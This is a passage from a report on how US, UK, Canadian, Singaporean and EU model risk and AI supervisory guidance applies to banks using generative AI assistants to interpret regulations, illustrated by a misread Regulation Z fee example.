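| Spreadsheet: 20,000 fees of $5 make $100,000 | Doubtful, since a sum is hardly an estimate | Not a model (simple arithmetic) |
| Fixed-rule software: "fee charged, so disclose" | Not a model | Not a model (fixed rules) |
| Generative AI: "Regulation Z does not apply" | Not a model, on the better reading | Not a model |
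| Generative AI: "95% confident that it does not apply" | Arguable, because of the percentage | Not a model (generative AI) |
| Older text classifier: 12% chance that the rule applies | Probably a model | Probably a model |

The last two rows together produce an odd result. A bank that trained an older kind of classifier to score the chance that a rule applies would probably have to treat it as a model. If the bank replaced the classifier with a generative tool that writes a full opinion, the guidance would no longer apply, although the opinion is harder to test than the score.

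Tools that search a document store are also hard to classify. The search step often ranks passages by a numerical score, with software that need not be generative. A strict reader of the guidance could therefore treat the search as a model and the writing as something else. The agencies do not define generative AI in the guidance, so each bank has to decide where to draw that line. The choice deserves some thought because a search that misses the definition of "finance charge" can produce the $5 error by itself.

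### What validation would mean for legal readings

A bank may still use model risk management methods on a tool the guidance does not cover. Some of these methods work well for legal interpretations, but one hardly works at all.

In validation, people independent of a model's developers check that the model is sound and works for its intended use. They begin with conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the design, data and assumptions. For a credit model, a validator asks whether the chosen variables are sensibly connected with default. For a rule-reading tool, the validator would ask which rule texts the document store holds, how old they are, whether a search for a coverage test also returns the definitions it depends on, and what instructions the tool adds to the user's question. A bank can answer these questions, although it usually can't inspect what a supplier's model learned in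 training. However, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accepted in 2026 that comparing a model with others may be more practical than studying the underlying theory.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the tool still works as conditions change. The bank could keep a set of questions with known answers and rerun it whenever the supplier updates the model or an agency amends a rule. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to test models by making small changes to the inputs, since a large change in the output can be a sign of instability. A bank can apply this test to a rule-reading tool by rewording the question. Rewording changed many answers in the insurance experiment by Purushothama and colleagues.

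The 2011 guidance also asked banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff reject or alter a model's output. Few banks are likely to keep such a record for legal questions, but doing so would take little effort. The share of readings that lawyers reject would give the bank a rough idea of how often the tool goes wrong, though a year with no rejections could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

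The agencies call comparing a model with an alternative "benchmarking". They warned in 2011 that a close match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". This is a particular danger when both are language models, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can do this for default forecasts, but nothing that later happens to a loan shows whether Regulation Z applied to it. The nearest substitute is a set of official answers, such as agency interpretations and court rulings. Back-testing, the best-known form of outcomes analysis, uses results from a period that was not used to build the model. A bank could imitate this by testing the tool on interpretations and rulings issued after the model's training ended, and by keeping those documents out of the tool's document store during the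 test.

The bank would not find many test questions that an agency or court has already answered. Suppose it finds 60 and the tool gets every one right. A tool with a true error rate of 5% would still have nearly a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the bank could not confidently rule out an error rate close to 5%. At that rate, the tool would misread about 60 of the 1,200 obligations in the earlier example. To rule out a rate above 1% with similar confidence, the bank would need about 300 correct answers in a row. Agencies and courts also tend to rule on contestable questions, so the bank might learn little from the test about how often the tool skips a word in a plain one.

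Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that cannot fully validate a model should record the problem, tell senior management and add other controls to compensate. For a tool that interprets rules, the obvious control is to have a qualified person read the rule, and how well this works depends on the quality of that person's review.

### Effective challenge

The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical review that can bring about change. Under the 2011 guidance, it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under the 2026 guidance reviewers need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

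The loss of the word "incentives" matters for rule reading. The Federal Reserve and OCC's longer 2011 document linked effective challenge to pay and corporate culture, and observed that people seldom question a result that suits them. That applies to the product manager who is told that the $5 loans are exempt. It may also apply to a compliance officer who is independent of the product team but has a reason to accept the answer, because 40 other questions are waiting that week.

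Validating a rule-reading tool also takes statistical and legal expertise, which banks usually keep in separate departments. Model validators are mostly statisticians, who can design a test of 300 questions but may not know that a loan fee is a finance charge. Bank lawyers know that, but few have ever measured an error rate.

The reviewer in the example has enough standing only if they can stop a launch, so a lawyer who can only add a comment to the file does not qualify, however good the comment is.

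### What still applies to an excluded tool

The agencies exclude generative AI from the guidance, but in the same footnote they say a bank should use its general approach to risk and governance to determine the "appropriate governance and controls" for tools outside the guidance. So the bank has to decide for itself which controls a rule-reading tool needs, and presumably be able to explain the decision.

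SR 11-7 was stricter on this point. It stated in a footnote that qualitative approaches outside the definition of a model "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". An AI-derived interpretation is a clear example of a qualitative approach. For rule reading, then, April 2026 changed less than the headlines about generative AI suggest. The tool was already outside the definition and remains so, but the agencies now ask for an appropriate process rather than a rigorous one.

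They also weakened the guidance as a whole. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This follows an OCC regulation on the role of guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Under that regulation, examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention (the usual formal finding that a bank has to fix something) merely because the bank departed from guidance. They may still cite guidance as an example of sound conduct when discussing how to comply with a law.

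In another footnote, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies warned that they may act on "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Even if this warning does not cover a tool that is not a model, the agencies can still act, because their power comes from banking statutes and the footnote only reminds banks of it. When the bank in the example makes 20,000 loans without the required disclosures, it breaks the Truth in Lending Act whether or not the tool counts as a model.

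An examiner who finds before the launch that the bank accepted a chatbot's answer without reading the regulation therefore has no specific standard to cite. The examiner can cite a breach of a federal statute only after the launch, when every loan is in breach.

### A poor fit or a gap

*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in the trade publication American Banker, reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it made room for responsible innovation. The commentary partly agrees. SR 11-7 suited statistical models, but applying it rigidly to large language models left banks unsure what compliance required, which slowed even careful projects. The problem with outcomes analysis supports this view, because a validator who had to back-test legal readings as if they were loan losses would have been tempted to produce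 a meaningless score or block the tool.

The article objects that the agencies withdrew the old framework without replacing it, even though examiners will keep asking questions. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and it argues that SR 26-2 is likewise a rule issued as guidance.

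That last point is weaker than it looks, because the Act's definition of a rule includes many documents that bind nobody. The Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can overturn them. The wording of SR 11-7 is better evidence that banks had to take it seriously. The Federal Reserve told all the banks it supervised to bring their policies into line with the "supervisory expectations" in the guidance. The 2026 text contains no such instruction and states the opposite about criticism.

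Two other commentators thought the lack of specific guidance should change little in practice. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, noted regulators' signals that AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argued that banks still had to face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had tools to check that these systems operate safely. Both are probably right about a bank that wants to manage the risks well, but the lack of guidance matters more for a bank whose managers ask what they must do, because the agencies gave them few specific requirements in April 2026.

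For rule reading, the gap is also older than the complaint suggests, since SR 11-7 never clearly covered written interpretations. Some banks may still have lost a useful habit of putting their AI assistants through model validation out of caution. This meant that someone independent had at least looked at the tool, and banks can now drop that step.

In April 2026 the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such requests invite comments and often precede new guidance. This one does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

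### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC acted first on its own, publishing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The bulletin sets out a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term federal agencies have used for artificial intelligence since an executive order of autumn 2026. It does not imply greater-than-human ability, and it includes ordinary office chatbots.

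The framework is addressed to examiners. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should look at what SI adds to existing risks, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. Banks still have good reason to read the framework because their examiners will be reading it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, makes the same point.

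The OCC explained in a footnote that the principles of the April guidance, Bulletin 2026-13, apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". The framework therefore covers much of what the April guidance left out, but it is only for OCC examiners and its wording is largely tentative, with frequent use of "may" and "could". The OCC also disclosed that it had used SI to help prepare the document, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

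The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the $5 fee, using illustrative questions that do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Subject | A question about the $5 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May staff use the assistant to decide whether a rule applies, or only to find the text? |
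| Risk | The consequences if an output is not fit for purpose | How many loans would depend on the answer? |
| Control | Ways to prevent inappropriate or unsafe actions | Who reads the definition of a finance charge before the answer becomes policy? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which person owns the interpretation? |
| Resilience | Detecting failures, containing them and putting them right | Can the bank find every policy, contract and loan that relied on the answer? |
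| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Do reviewers reject wrong readings when someone plants them? |

Several components bear directly on rule reading, including model risk management. Morrison Foerster reports that some model risk management principles "may be instructive" for SI, and that a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to a system that gives varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. The methods that the agencies excluded in April therefore appear as suggestions in November.

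The framework also separates human-in-the-loop review from "human-on-the-loop" monitoring, in which a person watches the system and can step in. Monitoring suits an agent that handles payments continuously, but it offers little protection when a bank relies for a year on a tool's answer to one legal question. Somebody has to review that answer before the bank adopts it.

The compliance component starts from the principle that SI does not change a bank's legal obligations and may help it meet them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the component then warns that the complexity, opacity and speed of SI can make it harder to work out how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or detect a breach. The warning seems to be about how rules apply to a bank's AI, such as how a lending law treats a credit decision made by a machine. The same warning fits when a bank uses AI to find out what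 the lending law requires, but an examiner would have to make that connection.

### Whether drafting help is low risk

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of SI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has delegated and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance".

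This is sensible for most drafting, because a clumsy email does less harm than a misdirected payment and a person reads the email before it goes out. But drafting assistance also includes helping a compliance officer write a policy on the $200 loans, and a flawed policy can do more harm than a misdirected payment.

If an agent sends 20,000 payments and gets 1% of them wrong, some of the 200 affected payees will complain, the accounts won't balance, and the bank can look up and correct each transaction. If the agent instead drafts one wrong interpretation of a disclosure rule, all 20,000 loans it applies to will lack their disclosures, and neither the accounts nor the monthly control will reveal the error.

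Some of the OCC's risk classification factors would capture this, including the consequence of the decision, its effect on customers, whether the bank can reverse it, and interdependencies, which for an interpretation are the policies, templates and controls that rest on it. Other factors would understate the risk, because the tool has no autonomy and no permission to touch any system. Operating volume, which may help determine how closely people should supervise SI, is tiny if the bank counts questions to the assistant and large if it counts the loans that follow.

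The OCC did qualify its example with "could", and the example depends on the word "limited". If a lawyer forms the interpretation and the tool only helps to write it up, the risk is low. If the officer pastes in the tool's conclusion, the use has gone beyond drafting, however the bank's inventory classifies it. The tool has then made the decision in practice, even though a human approved it and the bank formally delegated no authority.

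A bank could classify the risk of each interpretation instead of the tool. The same assistant might then be low risk when it tidies the wording of a training manual and high risk when it is used to decide whether a lending law applies to a new product. The 2026 guidance supports this approach, because in it the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that models developed to help meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than models for most other purposes. It would be strange if generative AI used to help meet those requirements carried less risk just because its output is a draft.

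### What examiners ask

Examiners had begun asking about AI well before the OCC published its framework. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were asking about AI in routine bank examinations. Multimodal's industry newsletter *FDIC approved a bank built for AI agents* reports that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask in every routine examination about AI governance, supplier risk and whether banks can shut a system down in an emergency. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

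These questions apply more to AI that acts than to AI that advises. A shutdown procedure is important for an agent that moves money. But if the $5 reading turns out to be wrong, switching off the assistant won't correct the policy, contract template and loan software that were based on it. The equivalent safeguard for an interpretation would be a list of everything the bank based on it.

State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), have gone into more practical detail. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. States also license and examine many nonbank lenders. If the lender in the running example is one of those, federal model risk guidance never applied to it, and a state examiner would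 be most likely to ask about its AI.

That examiner may not accept "none" as an answer. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) explains that a firm that reports no use of AI could still have to produce its software and supplier inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes. A supplier may have added AI to a product in a routine update, or employees may be using chatbots without permission. These records would help the examiner find the assistant behind an AI-derived interpretation if the firm had bought it. They would help less if a compliance officer had put the Regulation Z question to a chatbot on a personal phone, since the only trace at the firm might be a sentence in a policy.

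### The dispute over supervisory criticism

Politicians disagree about how easily examiners should be able to make a bank fix a weakness they find. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the federal agencies to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism, arguing that they could hold back oversight as AI risks grow, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. The federal agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance in 2026, and state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

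The senator was mainly concerned with cyber risk, where an attack can do great damage before an examiner finishes a report. The risks of rule reading are slower and less dramatic, but the limits could matter there too. One argument for the limits is that an examiner who can criticise a bank for departing from non-binding guidance in effect turns that guidance into a rule without the required rulemaking procedure. Another is that banks should not have to guess which of an agency's suggestions are compulsory.

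A higher bar for criticism weakens supervision before anything has gone wrong. An examiner who visits the bank a month before it launches the $200 loans may notice that nobody checked the AI tool's answer against the regulation. At that point no borrower has missed a disclosure, and the bank could correct the policy in an afternoon. The higher the bar, the more likely the examiner is to raise the problem only in conversation. Once the bank has made the loans, the examiner can cite the Truth in Lending Act, but the bank then has to correct 20,000 files.

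## Model risk rules in other countries that reach generative AI

A bank that can leave its rule-reading tool out of model risk management in the United States probably has to include it in the United Kingdom, and will have to consider it in Canada from May 2027. Singapore's supervisor has issued separate guidelines that apply to every kind of AI. The European Union's AI Act also covers the tool, but imposes very few requirements on a bank that uses it to read rules.

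These differences matter because a large bank may well buy one assistant for all its offices. Suppose the national bank in the running example has done so. The assistant has told the New York office that Regulation Z does not apply to the $200 loans. Compliance staff in London, Toronto and Singapore ask it similar questions about their own rules.

### A wider definition in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It is a supervisory statement, so it sets out expectations rather than binding rules. Its definition of a model begins like the 2011 US one, with a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical or similar techniques, but the output can be "quantitative or qualitative".

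The assistant fits this definition quite well because it applies statistical techniques to a question and produces an answer in words. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) lists breaches of law among the harms that model errors can cause, and it defines business decisions broadly enough to include launching a loan without disclosures. The PRA adds on its web page for the statement, *SS1/23* (2023), that the principles apply "regardless of technology".

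A bank could still argue that the tool is not a model. The PRA's background section describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and an answer such as "Regulation Z does not apply" is none of these. On this reading, the qualitative outputs the PRA had in mind were things like a risk grade of high, medium or low, which is plausible for a text published six months after the release of ChatGPT. But the passage about estimates is only background, and the PRA tells banks to adopt the definition that allows qualitative output. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework even to fixed-rule software, such as a decision tree, if it is complex and has a material bearing on decisions, so it would be strange if the PRA expected nothing for a language model.

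SS1/23 applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, and only if they have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) narrowed the policy to these firms after consultation, as it explained in *PS6/23* (2023). Insurers, credit unions and the UK branches of foreign banks are outside its scope. A US bank's London subsidiary may therefore have to treat the assistant as a model while the bank's London branch does not.

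### Listing, rating and owning the tool in London

A bank within the scope of SS1/23 would begin by entering the assistant in its model inventory. The PRA expects the entry to compare the model's intended use with its actual use. If a bank bought the assistant to draft emails but its compliance officers use it to decide which rules apply, an accurate entry would show the difference.

The bank would then place the assistant in a risk tier based on materiality and complexity. Materiality depends partly on size, such as the number of customers affected, and partly on the model's importance to decisions and its potential effect on the bank's solvency and financial performance. The $5 error affects 20,000 borrowers but totals only $100,000 in fees, which is trivial for a bank with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that thinks mainly about solvency would rate the assistant as low risk even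 though every loan breaks the law.

Complexity, by contrast, could put the assistant in a higher tier. The PRA expects higher risk where a model works on unstructured data, is hard to explain or gives results that the bank can't easily reproduce. The assistant has all three features, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme showed that repeating a legal question word for word can change the answer. So the assistant might combine low materiality with high complexity, and its tier would depend on how the bank weighs the two.

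Each model also needs an owner, a named individual who is accountable for its development, use and performance. Model users have a separate duty to take known limitations into account. These roles suit a credit model, but they don't clearly cover an assistant that interprets rules. The assistant's owner may be someone in technology who doesn't know about the $200 loans, and the user is the product manager who wanted to launch them. Neither is clearly responsible for the conclusion that Regulation Z does not apply, so the bank would have to name a third person, probably a lawyer or compliance officer. SS1/23 also makes a senior manager accountable for the whole framework, under a UK regime that raises separate questions about personal responsibility.

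### Canada's "intentionally broad" definition

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. The results only have to be useful to the business or to control functions such as compliance, so the $5 answer qualifies.

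The previous version of E-23 covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, according to DWW's commentary on the change, so it would not have covered the assistant. Until the new version takes effect in May 2027, model risk rules therefore treat the assistant in Toronto much as they do in New York.

Institutions told OSFI during the consultation that the new definition was too broad. OSFI replied in a covering letter, Munipalle's *Guideline E-23*, that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". OSFI also extended the guideline to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks, which the UK's rules exclude.

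OSFI uses risk ratings to limit the burden on banks. A bank has to identify all its models, but only those with more than negligible risk go into the full inventory and through the full cycle of review, approval and monitoring. Some institutions asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left institutions to make "risk-intelligent decisions" based on how they use the model, without saying yes or no.

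That answer works reasonably well for using AI to interpret rules, where the risk depends more on the question asked than on the tool. Summarising a conference speech and summarising Regulation Z are both "document summarisation", but a bank that gives them the same risk rating will misrate one of them.

E-23 is also stricter than it first appears, because OSFI bases the rating on inherent risk, meaning the risk before the bank counts its controls, and does not expect the risk that remains after controls to drive oversight. A bank therefore can't give the assistant a low rating simply because a lawyer checks the answers. The OCC's illustrative method does allow human oversight to affect a tool's risk tier. OSFI's approach is safer for tools that interpret rules, since a bank seldom knows how carefully its reviewers read, but it is less generous to a bank whose lawyers review the answers properly.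 Such a bank still gets some credit, because OSFI counts a model's autonomy towards the rating, and an assistant that only answers questions has little.

Institutions suggested that the deployment rules should not apply to models that produce a single output, but Munipalle declined to exempt them. OSFI considers that a model used outside a controlled production environment may deserve a higher risk rating than the bank first expected, because the usual controls no longer protect it. An example is a compliance officer who asks a chatbot one question and then writes a policy from the answer.

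OSFI lists the details a bank should keep for every model with more than negligible risk. The table shows some of them, with illustrative entries for the assistant.

| Field in the inventory | Entry for the assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The supplier's version on the date of each answer | The supplier may update it without the bank's agreement |
| Data sources | The rules in the document store, with their dates | The bank can't see the text the model learned from |
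| Approved uses | Finding rules; drafting readings for a lawyer to check | The same chat window accepts any other question |
| Limitations | Weak on chains of amendments and separate definitions | The bank has to discover these by testing |
| Dependencies | The search software and the supplier's model | The policies that rest on the answers may go unlisted |
| Next review | A fixed date, and every change of version | Rules also change between reviews |

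The entry on dependencies matters most for the $5 loans, because almost all the harm from a wrong reading occurs downstream. OSFI's draft explicitly mentioned downstream risks, but after institutions asked how far they should look, OSFI removed the reference and left them to decide what is reasonable. A reasonable bank using a rule-reading tool would at least list each policy that relies on one of the tool's answers.

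### Singapore's guidelines on all AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, applies its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, specifies that this includes generative AI and AI agents. MAS therefore avoided the argument about what a model is. The guidelines cover the assistant because it is AI, whether or not its $5 answer is an estimate.

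The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and on the skills and capacity to run AI systems by 7 October 2028. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) describes the guidelines as supervisory expectations that firms can tailor to their own risks. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

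Under the draft, a firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date inventory and assess how material each risk is. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the draft, explains that the inventory could list AI "use cases, systems or models". Listing systems would give the assistant a single entry and a single rating, while listing use cases would let the firm rate rule reading separately from routine drafting.

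In the draft, MAS proposed to judge materiality by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance is the most useful of these for interpreting rules, because it distinguishes an officer who reads the regulation and then consults the assistant from one who pastes in the assistant's answer. It is also hard to observe, since both officers may produce the same policy and the second has an incentive to claim to have read the regulation first. To assess reliance, a firm would have to look at how officers work, for instance by checking how often they open the rule before approving an interpretation.

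Firms in Singapore also have more practical help than firms elsewhere. In March 2026, MAS published a toolkit it had developed with a consortium of 24 firms. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, the toolkit includes a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, with case studies from participating firms. The handbook came out before the final guidelines, so firms should check it against them.

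The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) holds financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

### Validating and monitoring legal readings

The PRA and OSFI both expect independent validation. Validating an AI assistant that interprets rules takes both statistical and legal expertise, which banks usually keep in separate departments, and both supervisors partly address this problem. The PRA wants validators with technical expertise who also know the line of business that uses the model. OSFI suggests a team drawn from across the institution, with legal professionals where appropriate.

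The team would have more difficulty with outcomes analysis, which the PRA expects a bank to carry out on models bought from suppliers "using their own outcomes". The bank has no such outcomes for a legal reading, so the team would face the same obstacle as a validator under the US guidance.

The closest thing the bank has to a set of correct answers is its own lawyers' decisions. It could have a lawyer answer a sample of questions without seeing the assistant's answers, then count how often the two agree. This would measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the lawyer may also be wrong, and on contestable questions a disagreement might not be an error. The comparison is still worth making because it would expose mistakes like the one in the $5 answer, where a careful reading of one sentence settles the matter.

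The PRA expects a bank's board to set thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors. This is routine for credit models, since every bank expects some forecasts to be wrong. But if a board accepts a 3% error rate in an AI tool's readings of 1,200 obligations, it accepts 36 wrong readings before review, and some of those could become breaches of law. Few directors would want to approve that. They might prefer a limit of zero, which no tool or lawyer can meet. A more workable limit would apply to readings after review, with a lower tolerance for obligations that affect many customers.

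OSFI wants banks to track changes such as new versions of a supplier's software and to define when a drop in performance counts as a breach, but a small drop may be due to chance. Suppose a bank tests its AI assistant on 200 questions with known answers. The old version gets 190 right and the new one gets 184, with ten answers changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time, so the drop of six is weak evidence of a change in overall accuracy.

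The ten newly wrong answers are more informative than the total. The bank can check them for a shared cause, such as a definition in another section that the new version tends to skip. The four newly right answers are worth reviewing too, because the bank may have written policies that relied on the old version's wrong answers to similar questions.

After a bank retires a model, OSFI expects it to keep the model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, and to watch for downstream effects. A bank that uses a supplier's model over the internet may be unable to keep the old version once the supplier withdraws it. The bank would then have only the answers it had saved and the policies it had built on them.

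### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk and places most of its duties on high-risk uses. The two high-risk uses specific to finance are assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, except to detect fraud, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act does not list reading rules for a bank's own compliance, such as deciding whether a disclosure law applies to a product, as high-risk. Using the assistant to score loan applicants would be high-risk.

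The list includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret the law, so the legislators saw that a machine's reading of a legal text could do serious harm. But they limited that entry to courts and some forms of dispute resolution, which leaves out a bank's compliance department. The limit makes sense if the aim is to protect fair trials, but less so if the concern is how many people are affected, since one reading by a bank can determine what 20,000 borrowers are told.

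A compliance tool can also be high-risk because the list covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate staff behaviour. An assistant that explains a conduct rule is outside that entry, but a tool that checks and reports on whether individual traders obey the rule could well be inside it. A bank that buys both functions in one product should classify them separately.

For uses outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list, a bank's main duty is AI literacy. Since February 2025, firms that use AI have had to take measures so that their staff understand it well enough for the way they use it. For firms that use AI to interpret rules, that could mean teaching compliance officers that it can cite a real source and still reach a wrong conclusion. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including technical documentation.

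In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act. The main one would postpone the duties on high-risk uses, which were due to start in August 2026. This would not affect a tool to which those duties never applied. The Commission also proposed to remove firms' AI literacy duty and instead have governments and the Commission encourage literacy. The bank would then have almost nothing to do under the Act when it uses the assistant to read rules.

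The EU's financial authorities have mostly pointed firms back to existing law. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reminded investment firms that their ordinary duties to clients apply when they use AI, and that their management remains responsible. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions, but it concentrated on credit scoring. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) came closest to addressing AI that interprets rules. In an August 2025 opinion on AI in insurance that is neither banned nor high-risk under the AI Act, it asked insurers for governance, records and human oversight in proportion to the risk. An insurer that uses AI to interpret rules therefore has more specific guidance than a bank that does the same. Both must also comply with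 the EU's digital resilience law, which governs their technology suppliers.

### One tool under several supervisors

The table compares how each regime treats the assistant when compliance staff use it to read rules.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Does it cover the tool? | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | No | Guidance | April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | SS1/23 | Probably, at banks with internal model permission | Supervisory expectations | 17 May 2024 |
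| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Yes, in proportion to risk | Supervisory expectations | 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore | MAS guidelines on AI | Yes, in proportion to risk | Supervisory expectations | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| European Union | AI Act | Yes, but not as high-risk | Law | Literacy duty from February 2025 |

The only binding law in the table requires the least of banks. The supervisory expectations in the UK, Canada and Singapore are not legally binding but are much more detailed, and supervisors can ask banks to show how they have met them. For example, banks covered by SS1/23 should assess themselves against it at least once a year and give the PRA the results on request.

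An international bank could run the assistant as a model in London and Toronto and as ordinary office software in New York. That would follow the letter of each regime but be awkward in practice, because the London subsidiary can't rely on the New York office's approval if that office never validated the tool. The PRA lets a subsidiary build on its parent's validation if the parent's standards match SS1/23, but a footnote ties this to UK groups. In Canada, Munipalle warns that a parent's risk rating may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary or branch, so the Toronto office has to rate the assistant itself.

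The other option is to apply the strictest standard everywhere. The bank can share much of the work across countries, including the inventory entry, the checks on the search software and the tests with reworded questions. It needs separate legal questions for each country, because a tool that is accurate on UK rules may still misread Regulation Z. To rule out an error rate above 1% in each of four countries, the bank needs about 300 questions per country, or 1,200 in all, and lawyers in each country to settle the right answers.

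Offices also use each other's interpretations of rules. If a team in Toronto handles questions about US products, the $5 answer could come from a tool that Canadian staff have listed, rated and tested, and end up in a policy in New York, where none of those steps is required. The reverse is more worrying. An unchecked interpretation from New York could reach London as a finished group policy, and the London inventory would show no use of AI.

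Other offices can also learn from one office's tests. If the London office finds that the assistant often misses definitions in separate sections, the New York office has a specific reason to reread Regulation Z before it lends, even though the US guidance does not require it to test the tool.

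## What supervisors expect of the process behind an interpretation

A firm must control how it arrives at its interpretations of rules, even if the AI tool it uses to read them does not count as a model. Supervisors asked for this before ChatGPT existed, and one of their older letters fits AI-derived interpretations better than much of the newer guidance on AI does.

### Interpretations in regulatory returns

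The PRA's letter concerns regulatory returns, the reports on capital, lending and other matters that banks send to their supervisor. To complete a return, a bank has to interpret many of its terms, for example by deciding whether a loan to a sole trader counts as a loan to an individual or to a company. Grant Thornton's *Regulatory reporting now an s166 concern*, an accounting firm's note on an earlier PRA letter, reports that the PRA already expected firms to have the reasons for their key interpretations available.

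The PRA then commissioned reviews of larger firms by "skilled persons", outside experts who examine a firm at the regulator's request. The reviews included an opinion on each firm's schedule of key interpretations. Bailey and Jackson (2021), in *Thematic findings on the reliability of regulatory reporting*, told bank chief executives what the PRA had learned from these reviews and its other supervision. Some firms' interpretations lacked basic documentation, periodic review or appropriate sign-off. Firms had also often written interpretations into their systems' code, which causes problems if the facts behind an interpretation later change.

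Bailey and Jackson expected these firms to identify their key interpretations, validate them and correct them where appropriate. A firm that finds an error after submitting a return should work out its effect and resubmit if the error is material.

Suppose a bank's London subsidiary asks its AI assistant how to classify £200 million of small business loans. The assistant picks a class with a risk weight of 75%, but the right class has a weight of 100%. A programmer puts the answer into the reporting system, so the error is repeated in every return. The bank reports £150 million of risk-weighted assets instead of £200 million. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it reports a requirement of £12 million instead of £16 million. Reconciling the return to the general ledger, another of the PRA's expectations, would not expose the mistake because the loans total £200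 million in both, so someone has to check the definition of the class.

The PRA found that some firms had not formally registered their working spreadsheets and had no programme for reviewing the logic in them. The saved instructions a compliance team uses to question a chatbot are a similar homemade tool, and a firm could easily overlook them in the same way.

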